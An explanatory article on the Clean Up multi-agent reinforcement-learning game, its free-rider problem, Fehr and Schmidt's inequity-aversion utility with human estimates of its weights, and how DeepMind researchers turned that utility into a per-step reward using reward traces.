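# Advantageous inequity aversion and cooperation in the Clean Up game

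## The Clean Up game and its free-rider problem

Clean Up is a simulated game in which a small group of learning agents gathers apples from an orchard. The apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, but the river keeps filling with waste, and agents earn nothing for cleaning it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind used the game to test an idea from behavioural economics in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). They built agents that lose reward whenever they have recently earned more than the others, a trait called advantageous inequity aversion. Groups of these agents cleaned more and earned more than groups of selfish ones. The game has since become a standard test of cooperation, and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites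 a dozen studies that use it.

### Learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that improves by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward, which the game's designer has attached to certain events. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions, or more exactly into a probability for each possible action. In Clean Up a neural network stores the policy, and learning consists of adjusting the network so that the policy brings in more reward. The agent aims at the whole stream of future reward, with later rewards counting for less:

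$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in the 2025 study, an apple eaten 50 steps from now counts for about 0.6 of an apple eaten now.

The 2018 agents use actor-critic learning. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second output of the network that estimates how much discounted reward the agent can expect from its present situation. After a short run of steps, the algorithm adds up the rewards, adds the critic's estimate for everything after that, and subtracts the critic's estimate from the start of the run. The actions just taken become more probable if the result is positive, meaning that things went better than expected, and less probable if it is negative. When an action such as cleaning the river brings reward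 only after the run has ended, it can get credit for that reward only if the critic already estimates a higher value for the new situation than for the old one.

Five such agents learn at the same time but independently, each with its own network, experience and reward. Each agent's environment includes the other four, whose behaviour changes as they learn, so actions that earned reward early in training may stop earning it later.

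### The rules

The agents move about a grid for 1,000 steps, and then the game resets. In *Should I tear down this wall?*, Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2020) give the grid's size as 18 by 25 cells, with the river on one side and the orchard on the other. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1 and is the only source of positive reward.

At every step a new patch of waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it. At this saturation point, no more waste appears and no apples grow. Each episode starts at saturation with no apples in the orchard, so nobody can eat until somebody has cleaned. To clean, an agent must walk to the river and fire a cleaning beam, which removes waste within a limited range. Every agent also has a fining beam. A hit subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the user's, and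 a miss subtracts nothing.

The rule for apple growth needs a correction. In their appendix Hughes and colleagues (2018) give the probability of a new apple as 0.125x, where x is the "saturation" of the river. Taken literally, that makes a filthy river the best one for apples. It contradicts the main text of the same paper, where waste lowers the growth rate linearly until nothing grows, and it contradicts the appendix's own remark that somebody has to clean before anyone can earn a reward. Later descriptions side with the main text. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, have growth falling linearly as waste builds up, and so do Kramár and colleagues and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021). Hughes and colleagues (2025) write the rule out in full. Let $w$ be the share of the river under waste, $w_{\max}$ the share at which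 growth stops, and $w_{\min}$ the share below which growth is at its fastest. Between those two levels,

$$P(\text{apple}) = P_{\max} \cdot \frac{w_{\max} - w}{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}$$

The likeliest reading of the 2018 appendix is therefore that 0.125 is the top rate, reached when the river is spotless, which gives $0.125\,(1 - w/0.4)$. With 20% of the river under waste the probability is 0.0625; at 40% it is zero. The downward slope is beyond doubt. The top rate is less certain, since the 2025 study, which largely kept the established settings, lists 0.03 for its learning agents and a cut-off at 32%. (Readers who go to the literature will meet a related slip: both McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) have apples growing at a rate "inversely related to the cleanliness" of the river,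 where they plainly mean its pollution.)

The version in *Melting Pot 2.0*, a collection of test games for groups of agents, has seven players, and its beam takes whoever it hits out of play for 50 steps instead of fining them. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses this version, with the cut-off at 40%. Because such details vary, raw scores from different papers are seldom comparable.

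### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something costly to provide that benefits everyone, including those who did not provide it. Economists study the problem with a simple laboratory game, which Hughes and colleagues (2025) use as their point of comparison. Each of $n$ players holds $e$ tokens and puts some number $c$ of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by $M$ and divides it equally, so that player $k$ ends up with

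$$u_k = e - c_k + \frac{M}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j, \qquad 1 < M < n$$

In the usual version, four players hold 20 tokens each and $M$ is 1.6, so a token in the pot is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who put it there. Each player ends with 32 if all four give everything and 20 if nobody gives. But if one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 44 and each of the other three ends with 24. Free riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it, and in this game a player earns more by free riding whatever the others do.

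In Clean Up the public good is the growth rate of the orchard, and a free rider is an agent that eats apples and never cleans. Contributing is harder than in laboratory games, where a player only chooses how many tokens to give. An agent must leave the orchard, walk to the river and aim its beam well, and it must do this repeatedly because the waste keeps coming. It cannot eat while it cleans. All agents share the growth rate, but each apple goes to whoever reaches it first, and the agent that made the apple grow is away at the river.

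### When a game is a social dilemma

In the token game, cooperating is a single move. In Clean Up it is a long course of behaviour, and no one step of it is cooperative in itself. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced the notion of a sequential social dilemma for such cases, treating cooperativeness as a property of policies. The definition that Hughes and colleagues (2018) give for larger groups starts by marking out two sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting. Write $R_c(k)$ for what a player earns on average by cooperating when $k$ of the others cooperate, and $R_d(k)$ for what it earns by defecting. (The 2018 paper sometimes counts all cooperators and sometimes only the others; counting the others throughout avoids confusion.) A game with $N$ players is a sequential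 social dilemma if

1. everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: $R_c(N-1) > R_d(0)$;
2. cooperating among cooperators beats being the only cooperator: $R_c(N-1) > R_c(0)$;
3. there is a temptation to defect, from fear, from greed or from both. Fear means that $R_d(k) > R_c(k)$ when $k$ is small: with few others cooperating, a cooperator would do better to defect too. Greed means that $R_d(k) > R_c(k)$ when $k$ is large: with most others cooperating, it pays to exploit them.

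A Schelling diagram, which the economist Thomas Schelling devised in the 1970s, plots the two curves against $k$. For the token game, if players give all or nothing, the cooperator's line is $8 + 8k$ and the defector's is $20 + 8k$. Both lines rise because every extra contributor helps everyone. The defector's line is 12 tokens higher at every $k$, so players have both fear and greed as reasons to defect.

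The curves for Clean Up can't be worked out by hand, so Hughes and colleagues (2018) measured them. They removed some agents' ability to clean, which forced those agents to free ride, and gave the others a small extra reward tied to the group's earnings so that they would learn to clean. After training groups with different mixtures of the two types, they plotted what each type earned. The game met the first two conditions and showed greed, because an agent with four cleaning partners earned more by not cleaning. Hughes and colleagues (2025) do not list fear among the game's properties when they revisit that diagram, and their human players produced the same pattern.

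Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) redrew the diagram using a different method in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of several such games. They used agents trained on a reward shared by the whole group as cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as defectors, then averaged over 30 episodes. Their diagram also showed greed. In their version, apples don't grow unless at least three agents clean.

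The absence of fear means that an agent whose partners all refuse to clean has little to lose by cleaning, since the orchard is empty anyway. Yet selfish learners in Clean Up typically end with scores near zero, even though the payoffs alone would suggest that a few agents would clean and the rest would live off them. The game of Chicken has a similar outcome, because each driver would rather the other swerved but would still swerve to avoid a crash. Where it takes three cleaners to grow an apple, a group with none can also be stuck, because no agent gains by starting alone. The diagram cannot explain the low scores by itself, because its cooperators had a group reward to guide them. It shows what agents earn once they can clean competently, but selfish agents must first learn to do so without that reward.

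The obstacle is that any reward for cleaning is delayed. Hughes and colleagues (2018) call a dilemma intertemporal if a defecting policy earns the most in the short term, whatever the others are doing. Clean Up fits this definition once there are apples to eat, because harvesting them earns more over the next few steps than cleaning does. The agent then has to work out which earlier action caused a later reward, a problem called temporal credit assignment.

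### How cleaning dies out

Early in training, five selfish agents still act almost at random. The river is saturated and the orchard is bare. The agents wander about firing both beams, and the fines outweigh everything else in the group's return because each hit takes 51 points from it. In McKee and colleagues' selfish populations, returns began below zero and rose quickly as the agents learned to stop fining one another, but the agents never learned to clean.

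Suppose one agent happens to be at the river and clears enough waste to bring it from 40% down to 36%. Under the corrected rule, the probability of a new apple rises from zero to 0.0125. Some steps later an apple appears in the orchard, quite possibly outside the cleaner's window, and a second agent nearby eats it. The second agent has done better than its critic predicted, so the update makes its recent actions, walking into the orchard and staying there, more probable. The cleaner has received no reward, so its cleaning is not reinforced.

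A cleaner that leaves for the orchard arrives after the other agents, and waste builds up in the river again at one patch every two steps. Even if the cleaner gets an apple, the actions closest in time to that reward are walking and eating. Credit for the cleaning has to come through the critic, which must have learned over many episodes that less waste now means more apples later. Discounting is a minor part of the difficulty, since a delay of 50 steps reduces the apple's value by only 40%. The larger part is that the cleaner's reward depends so heavily on where the other four agents are standing.

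So the agents learn to collect apples faster than they learn to clean the river. As all five spend more time among the apples, fewer apples grow, until the river stays saturated with waste and every policy earns zero reward. The agents then have almost nothing to learn from, because no action turns out better than expected, and only a lucky burst of random cleaning could make apples grow again. In a GitHub thread that joonleesky (2019) opened under the title *train_baseline might not working in cleanup environment*, a commenter who had used the game at DeepMind gave much the same account, saying that cleaners cannot see the apples they cause to grow, the reward comes late, and the other agents eat so many of the apples that an agent that has learned to clean will unlearn it.

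That testimony is informal, but Eccles and colleagues have experimental evidence that agents unlearn cleaning. They trained a selfish agent alongside partners that earned extra reward for matching its behaviour, so that if it stopped cleaning, they would too. The group reached good outcomes under that pressure. When training continued without the imitating partners, the selfish agents went back to free riding. They had already found a better way to play, so a failure to discover cleaning cannot fully explain free riding.

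Understanding the game does not seem to be enough either. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put language models into a variant of Clean Up in which the players must also discover which tools remove which waste. The models were told that apples depend on the river, and discovering the tools often raised their scores, yet fewer and fewer of them did the cleaning. In a mixed team, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing for everybody but reduced its own return by doing so. Even the strongest model did not escape the dilemma, although it discussed it explicitly in its private notes. Such agents have far less trouble connecting a clean river with more apples, but they can still gain by leaving the cleaning to others.

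## Aversion to being ahead, as economists define it

In the four-player token game, a lone free rider gains 12 tokens by not contributing and ends 20 ahead of everyone else. A player who cares only about tokens will free ride, but one who dislikes being so far ahead might prefer to contribute. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) described such a player precisely in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They wanted to explain why people in experiments share fairly in some games and act selfishly in others. They found that one utility function could account for most of the evidence, provided that people differ in how much they mind inequality.

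### The utility function

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the payoffs of $n$ players. Player $i$'s utility is

$$U_i = x_i \;-\; \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) \;-\; \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

The first term is the player's own payoff. The second term is the sum of $i$'s shortfalls relative to each player who has more, divided by the number of other players and multiplied by α. The third is the same calculation for $i$'s leads over players who have less, with the weight β. A player in the middle of a group loses utility from both kinds of inequality. Suppose that $i$ has 10 and the other four have 14, 10, 6 and 2. The average shortfall is 4/4 = 1 and the average lead is (4 + 8)/4 = 3, so with α = 1 and β = 0.5 the utility is 10 − 1 − 1.5 = 7.5.

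Dividing by $n-1$ keeps inequality from weighing more heavily just because the group is larger. The comparison is self-centred, meaning that player $i$ minds the gaps between $i$ and the others but not those among the others.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. The reason for the upper limit is easiest to see with two players. When $i$ is ahead, the utility becomes

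$$U_i = (1-\beta)\,x_i + \beta\,x_j$$

At β = 0.5 the two payoffs count equally, so the player doesn't care who gets the next dollar. At β = 1 the player's own payoff no longer counts, and the player would throw away a dollar just to shrink the lead. Fehr and Schmidt found that very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 will pay a dollar to reduce the payoff of someone who is ahead by $1.25, and they thought, based on bargaining experiments, that some people are like this.

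The lower limit, β ≥ 0, leaves out people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed such people exist, but calculated that they would make almost no difference to the outcomes of the games they analyzed. The assumption that β is no larger than α rests on a 1989 study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked people to rank ways of dividing money between themselves and another person. The subjects strongly disliked having less than the other person. Many also disliked having more, but this dislike was significantly weaker.

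### How β can sustain contributions

In the token game, each token in the pot pays every player $a = M/n$, where $M$ is the multiplier. Suppose that all players are contributing the same amount and one of them considers holding back a token. She keeps the token but loses the $a$ that it would have paid her, a net gain of $1-a$. Everyone else loses $a$. Her lead over each of them is therefore $(1-a) + a = 1$, whatever the value of $a$, and it costs her β. Holding back changes her utility by

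$$\Delta U = (1 - a) - \beta$$

so she has no reason to do it when $a + \beta \ge 1$.

If five players have 20 tokens each, $a = 0.4$, and everyone gives everything, each ends with 40. A player who instead withholds all 20 tokens gets 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 52, while the others get 32, so her lead over each of them is 20. Her utility from withholding is therefore 52 − 20β, which is more than 40 only if β is below 0.6. With β = 0.5 it is 42, so she free rides, and with β = 0.7 it is 38, so she contributes.

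A player whose β is below that line contributes nothing, whatever the others do. A token in the pot returns $a$ to her and saves her at most β in inequality, and together these are worth less than the token. Above the line, her choice depends on the others. If the other four give nothing and she gives all 20 tokens, everyone receives 8 from the pot. She ends with 8 and the others with 28, so she is behind and β has no effect. Even with α = 0, she would do better to keep her 20. Aversion to being ahead therefore adds a good outcome without removing the bad one. If all five players have β = 0.7, it is stable for everyone to give everything, for everyone to give nothing, or for everyone to give the same amount in between, such as 7 tokens. Which of these a group reaches depends on what its members expect of one another, and how many free riders a contributor will tolerate depends on α. The theory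 describes settled behaviour, and Fehr and Schmidt say that it can't explain how play changes from round to round.

Group size doesn't appear in the condition, but in many games $a$ falls as the group grows, because more players share each token and the contributor gets less of it back. If $M$ stays at 1.6, the β a player needs rises from 0.6 in a group of four to 0.8 in a group of eight and 0.9 in a group of sixteen.

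A player who wants to reduce her lead also loses least by contributing. Suppose one of five players is well ahead of the rest. Giving a token to one of them lowers her average lead by 1.25 tokens, since her own payoff drops by 1 and one of the four others gains 1. By a calculation Fehr and Schmidt make for a bargaining game, this is worth doing only if β is above 0.8. Throwing the token away lowers the lead by 1 and requires a β above 1. Putting it into the pot also lowers the lead by 1 but returns 0.4 of the token to her, so a β of 0.6 is enough. A player with β = 0.7 would therefore contribute alongside the others but would not give tokens away or destroy them.

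### Envy, altruism, target ratios and guilt

Several other motives can produce the same contribution, but a single choice can separate them. Suppose someone must pick one of four divisions between herself and another person: 11 for herself and 2 for the other, 10 and 5, 9 and 9, or 8 and 14. The table gives the utility of each division under four motives, with the preferred division in bold.

| Motive | 11 and 2 | 10 and 5 | 9 and 9 | 8 and 14 |
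|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead (β = 0.5, α = 0) | 6.5 | 7.5 | **9** | 8 |
| Envy (α = 0.5, β = 0) | **11** | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Altruism (own payoff plus half the other's) | 12 | 12.5 | 13.5 | **15** |
| Target ratio of 2 to 1 (0.1 lost per degree of error) | 9.4 | **10** | 7.2 | 4.6 |

Envy is the usual name for α. An envious player who is ahead acts just like a selfish one, and one who contributes while others free ride is worse off for minding it. Envy can still support cooperation, but by way of punishment. Fehr and Schmidt point to an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who had contributed. Roughly 80% contributed everything in the final round, whereas most of the same people gave close to nothing when they could not punish. A contributor who has fallen behind a free rider can narrow the gap if the fine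 costs the free rider more than it costs the contributor. (Clean Up's fining beam offers this bargain on extravagant terms, at 50 to 1.)

Altruism is harder to tell apart from β. For a player who is ahead, the two-player formula above is a weighted average of the two payoffs, and an altruist could have the same formula. Choices between divisions that leave a player ahead therefore cannot separate the two motives. The motives can lead to different choices once the player is behind, because an altruist still values the other person's gains. In the five-player game, an altruist who gives weight 0.3 to her own payoff and 0.7 to the average payoff of the others contributes even if nobody else does, since 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 28 = 22 is more than 20. An inequality-averse player with β = 0.7 contributes only if others do too.

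In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, this altruist has a positive β and a negative α. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, instead call that combination a concern for efficiency and keep the word "altruistic" for a negative α with β at zero. Under either definition, altruism fails to explain why people often reject low offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Rejecting an offer leaves both players poorer, so an altruist would never do it.

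In psychology, social value orientation describes how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. McKee and colleagues turn it into a target ratio for their learning agents. They convert the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own into an angle, as if the two were the legs of a right triangle, and subtract reward in proportion to the distance from a target angle. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° everyone gets the same, and a ratio of 2 to 1 in the agent's favour is about 27°. An agent with that last target incurs no penalty when it has twice as much as the others, but is penalised when rewards are equal. Even with a target of 45°, the penalty differs from β's, because it is the same for a lead of 100 to 50 as for a lead of 10 to 5, while β's is ten times larger for the first.

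Guilt aversion is the concept most easily confused with aversion to being ahead, because many economists call β the "guilt" parameter. It belongs to psychological game theory, in which a player's utility can depend on beliefs as well as on payoffs. A guilt-averse player dislikes giving people less than they expected. If she loses half a point for every point of the other person's disappointment, her choice in the example follows the other person's expectation: she picks 11 and 2 if the other person expects 2, 10 and 5 if the other expects 5, and so on up to 8 and 14. She can be far ahead without discomfort as long as nobody expected more. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) therefore discuss guilt aversion separately from preferences about how payoffs are distributed. Applying β requires knowing only what everyone earned. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of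 their model partly because psychological game theory is much harder to apply, especially to games with many players.

### How strong the aversion is in people

Fehr and Schmidt made rough estimates of α and β from earlier ultimatum experiments. They put 30% of people at β = 0, 30% at 0.25 and 40% at 0.6, an average of 0.315. They put 30% at α = 0, 30% at 0.5, 30% at 1 and 10% at 4, an average of 0.85. In a public goods game with $a = 0.4$, only the 40% of people with β = 0.6 would just reach the threshold for contributing.

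Nunnari and Pozzi later combined 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles, counting the more precise ones more heavily. The average β was 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396), and the average α was 0.467 (0.302 to 0.642). At that β, someone who is ahead would give up about 50 cents to raise another person's payoff by a dollar. A β this low falls well short of what contributing requires in most public goods games, because a player with β = 0.33 contributes only if they get back at least 0.67 for each token.

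These averages look like support for the claim that people mind being ahead less than they mind being behind, but the support is weak. The difference between the two is not statistically significant. Of the 140 cases in which researchers estimated both weights, α was the larger in only 57. When Nunnari and Pozzi corrected for the possibility that journals favour certain results, the order reversed, with α at 0.34 and β at about 0.40. (They saw no compelling evidence of such a bias, so the correction may be unnecessary.)

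The estimates depend on the type of experiment. In simple choices between divisions of money, where the other person can do nothing, the average α is 0.24 and the average β is 0.37. In games where both players' actions matter, the average α rises to 0.83 and the average β drops to 0.23. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people in such games tend to see one another as opponents. These strategic games are the closer parallel to Clean Up. The assumption that β is no larger than α holds in them on average, but people also mind being ahead less in these games than in the simple choices.

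Aversion to being ahead also varies by region. The average β is about 0.48 in studies from Southern Europe and about 0.28 in those from Northern Europe and the United States, though only six of the studies come from Southern Europe. Envy (α) seems to vary in the opposite direction, from about 0.27 in Southern Europe to 0.60 in Northern Europe, but that difference is less certain. The raw estimates of α are more scattered than those of β. This evidence does not clearly show that β depends more on where people live than α does.

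A harder test is whether a person's β, measured in one game, predicts what the same person does in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had 72 students play four games, told them no results until the end, and could calculate both weights for 61 of them. To measure β, they had each student choose repeatedly between keeping £20 while a partner got nothing and an equal split, which rose in steps from £0 to £20 each. Someone who switches to the equal split at about £12 each gives up £8 to remove a £20 lead, which implies a β of roughly 0.4. They took α from the lowest offer each student would accept in an ultimatum game. The two weights were uncorrelated, and 23 of the 61 students had a β larger than their α.

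The students also played a two-person public goods game in which each pound contributed returned £0.70 to each player, so the theory predicts that students with β below 0.3 would give nothing. Of the 20 students below this threshold, 13 (65%) contributed something, as did 31 of the 41 above it (76%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The total number who gave nothing, 17, was close to the predicted 20, but only seven of the 17 were below the threshold.

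Students' expectations could explain some of the theory's failure, because a student above the threshold should contribute only if he or she expects the partner to do so, and the experiment didn't control expectations. They can't explain the thirteen below the threshold, who should have given nothing in any case. In another of the games, the second player didn't have to guess what the partner would do. If the first player cooperated, the second chose between £14 each and a selfish option that paid £17 to the chooser and £7 to the partner. A second player with β above 0.3 should then take the equal payoff, because the extra £3 comes with a lead of £10. β did help to predict behaviour in this game, as 19 of the 41 students above the threshold cooperated, against 4 of the 20 below it. Even so, more than half of those who should have cooperated took the £17.

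Blanco and colleagues conclude that the model works for groups because it reflects different motives in different games, such as a wish to return a kindness in one and a dislike of unequal payoffs in another. They also conclude that people who have one of these motives often lack the others. Fehr and Schmidt had already noted that a positive α or β could reflect a response to other people's intentions as well as a direct concern for equality. Researchers still disagree about how well individual behavior can be predicted. Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues studied a representative sample of Danes instead of students in their 2021 paper, *Distributional preferences explain individual behavior across games and time*.

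## From a utility to a learning agent's reward

Fehr and Schmidt's utility is calculated from one payoff for each player, such as the tokens each holds at the end of the game. A learning agent in Clean Up receives rewards over 1,000 steps, and two agents that eat equally often will seldom eat at the same moment. Hughes and colleagues (2018) call this the main problem in extending the utility to games with many steps.

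Applied to each step's rewards, the formula subtracts β when an agent eats an apple while nobody else is eating, because the agent is ahead by 1 on that step. If nobody eats on the next step, the lead is gone. The agent therefore loses the same β per apple whether it has eaten 50 fewer apples than the others or 50 more. Comparing totals at the end of the episode would rank the agents correctly, but an agent would then have to work out which of 1,000 earlier actions had caused the penalty. Selfish agents already fail to learn cleaning because its reward comes so late.

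The comparison therefore needs a running measure of each agent's recent rewards. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) likewise argue in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* that social preferences should depend on rewards averaged over time, so that the exact timing of each player's rewards matters little.

### The reward trace

The measure that Hughes and colleagues chose is a reward trace, a running sum in which older rewards count for less. For each agent $j$ it is

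$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is the agent's reward from the game at step $t$, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen by the designer. An apple adds 1 to the trace, and every later step multiplies what is left by γλ. The trace starts from zero in each episode (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*), so no agent carries a lead into the next. The formula keeps a fading record of rewards. It resembles the eligibility trace, an older reinforcement learning technique that keeps a fading record of recent situations so that a later reward can be credited to them.

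If an agent eats ρ apples per step on average, its trace climbs until each step's decay cancels each step's gain. At that point $e = \gamma\lambda e + \rho$, which gives

$$e \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

So the trace measures an agent's recent rate of eating, multiplied by a constant that depends on how slowly the memory fades.

Hughes and colleagues publish no value for γ or λ, but later papers do. Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2018 paper, use a single factor of 0.975 in place of the product γλ. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) sets λ to 0.95 and γ to 0.99 for the inequity-averse agents in its small versions of Clean Up. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) sets λ to 0.9 and γ to 0.99 in other games.

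| Paper | Decay factor per step | Steps until an apple counts for half | Average trace at one apple every ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.975 | 27 | 4.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.941 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Demir and colleagues | 0.891 | 6 | 0.9 |

With a factor of 0.975, the trace separates two cases in which the step-by-step tax on an agent that eats would be the same. In the first, two agents each eat one apple every ten steps, five steps apart. Each moves ahead by 0.53 when it eats and falls behind when the other eats, so its lead averages 0.25 over time. In the second, only one agent eats, at the same pace, and its lead averages 4, about sixteen times as much.

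The memory is still short compared with an episode of 1,000 steps. Suppose that two agents swap roles every 100 steps, one eating an apple every ten steps while the other cleans. Although they earn the same in the long run, the first agent's trace climbs to 3.7 during its turn in the orchard and sinks to 0.3 by the end of its turn at the river, and each agent incurs a penalty during much of its time in the orchard. A group that shares the work in long shifts therefore loses more reward than one that alternates quickly.

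### The penalty, step by step

With traces in place of payoffs, the utility becomes a reward that the agent can receive at every step. Hughes and colleagues call it the subjective reward:

$$\text{subjective reward of } i = r_i - \alpha_i\,\text{behind}_i - \beta_i\,\text{ahead}_i$$

The first term is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the game. The other two are intrinsic rewards, which the designer adds inside the agent. They depend on the agent's average lead and average shortfall, which the current traces of all $N$ agents determine:

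$$\text{ahead}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,e_j<e_i}(e_i-e_j), \qquad \text{behind}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,e_j>e_i}(e_j-e_i)$$

The β term in the published equation contains a typographical error. Both traces carry the subscript $j$, so a literal reading subtracts the other agent's trace from itself. The paper describes β as the weight on doing better than others, so the intended difference must be the agent's own trace minus the other's. Demir and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues both print it that way.

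(An earlier version of the paper, *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), has a different formula, which multiplies each trace by the current step's reward before comparing. An agent whose trace had just reached 1 would then count as ahead of a partner with a trace of 10, if the first was eating at that moment and the second was not. The published formula compares the traces themselves, which removes the fault.)

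An example with one eater and one cleaner shows how the penalty appears and disappears. Let β = 0.05 (the value that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results), α = 0, and γλ = 0.9 to keep the arithmetic simple. The eater finds apples at steps 1, 2 and 4. The cleaner earns nothing until it eats at steps 7 and 8.

| Step | Eater's apples | Eater's trace | Cleaner's trace | Eater's lead | Eater's subjective reward |
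|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 1.71 | −0.086 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.54 | 0 | 2.54 | 0.873 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.29 | 0 | 2.29 | −0.114 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.06 | 0 | 2.06 | −0.103 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.043 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 0 | 0 |

The eater still gets a positive reward whenever it eats an apple, but its reward on other steps is now below zero. Its penalty is largest at step 4. The penalty then shrinks by a tenth per step while neither agent eats, and by more than half at step 7, when the cleaner gets an apple. At step 8 the cleaner counts as ahead because its apples are more recent, although it has eaten two to the eater's three. It loses about 0.012 from its reward on that step.

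The learning agent's β of 0.05 is on a different scale from the average of 0.33 that Nunnari and Pozzi found in people. People in those experiments weigh a lead once, whereas the learning agent is penalized for its lead on every step until the lead has gone. The later penalties from a single apple can therefore add up to far more than 0.05.

The trace also counts fines. When one agent hits another with the fining beam, the target's trace drops by 50, which puts every other agent far ahead of it. In a group of five whose traces were all zero, each bystander loses about 0.64 on that step and a little less on each later step until the target's trace recovers. The agent that fired loses nearly as much, in addition to the 1 it loses for firing. Agents with a positive β therefore have a reason to avoid fining anyone who is not already well ahead of them.

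### Pairs of agents and the group average

The β term adds up an agent's leads over each of the others and divides by the number of others. This equals the agent's lead over the average of the others when it is ahead of everyone, but differs when anyone is ahead of it.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula averages an agent's leads and shortfalls separately and gives each average its own weight. Suppose an agent's trace is 5 and the other four agents have traces of 10, 0, 0 and 0. Its leads over them are 0, 5, 5 and 5, which average 3.75. It trails only one agent, by 5, so the average shortfall, which the α term covers, is 5/4 = 1.25. The others' mean is 2.5, so the agent's lead over the mean is only 2.5. In general, the lead over the mean equals the average lead minus the average shortfall, so a comparison with the mean would let the shortfall cancel part of the lead.

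This matters in a group with more than one free rider. If the agent with 10 keeps eating and reaches 20, the mean of the others rises to 5, and an agent that compared itself with the mean would no longer count as ahead. Under the pairwise rule its penalty stays the same, since the three agents with nothing still have nothing. The penalty falls only when its own trace falls or when the agents behind it get apples. The target-ratio agents of McKee and colleagues, by contrast, compare their own trace with the others' average, as the formula given by Demir and colleagues shows.

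### Where the penalty enters learning

Hughes and colleagues replace the game's reward with the subjective reward throughout the actor-critic algorithm, so both the actor and the critic learn from the penalty. The critic learns to predict future penalties along with future apples, so it assigns a lower value to a situation in which the agent is far ahead than to the same situation with equal traces. The actor then learns to prefer actions that lead away from such situations.

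The critic can predict the penalty only if its input shows who is ahead. An agent sees only part of the map, and even a view of the whole map would not show who ate what 20 steps ago. Hughes and colleagues therefore let every agent observe all the players' traces at each step. The agent's policy can then also depend on the traces. For example, the agent could go to the river when it is ahead and to the orchard when it is behind.

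A designer could instead leave the reward and the critic alone and change only the weight that each action gets in the actor's update. Mohamed and colleagues tried both this and a penalty in the reward, with agents that estimate one another's rewards. In one of their games, Escape Room, some agents must give up 1 point of reward to pull a lever before the others can leave and receive 10. Inequity-averse agents reached the best possible group score at every group size tested, from three to twelve, when the penalty was in the reward, but scored zero at every size when the comparison was only in the update. Mohamed and colleagues explain that an agent can learn to avoid a penalty in its reward, whereas a comparison in the update only changes how much each agent's results count, and nothing pushes the agent to stop being ahead. They tuned the two kinds of agent separately, so other settings differed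 too, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Adding to an agent's reward is risky if the designer wants only to speed up learning, because the agent may learn to pursue the addition instead of the task. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) note in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that only a small class of additions provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The best-known class is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, and the agent receives the change in score at every step:

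$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

When these additions are discounted and summed over an episode, the scores between the first and the last cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. The final score is zero, so the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, and the additions cannot make one policy better than another.

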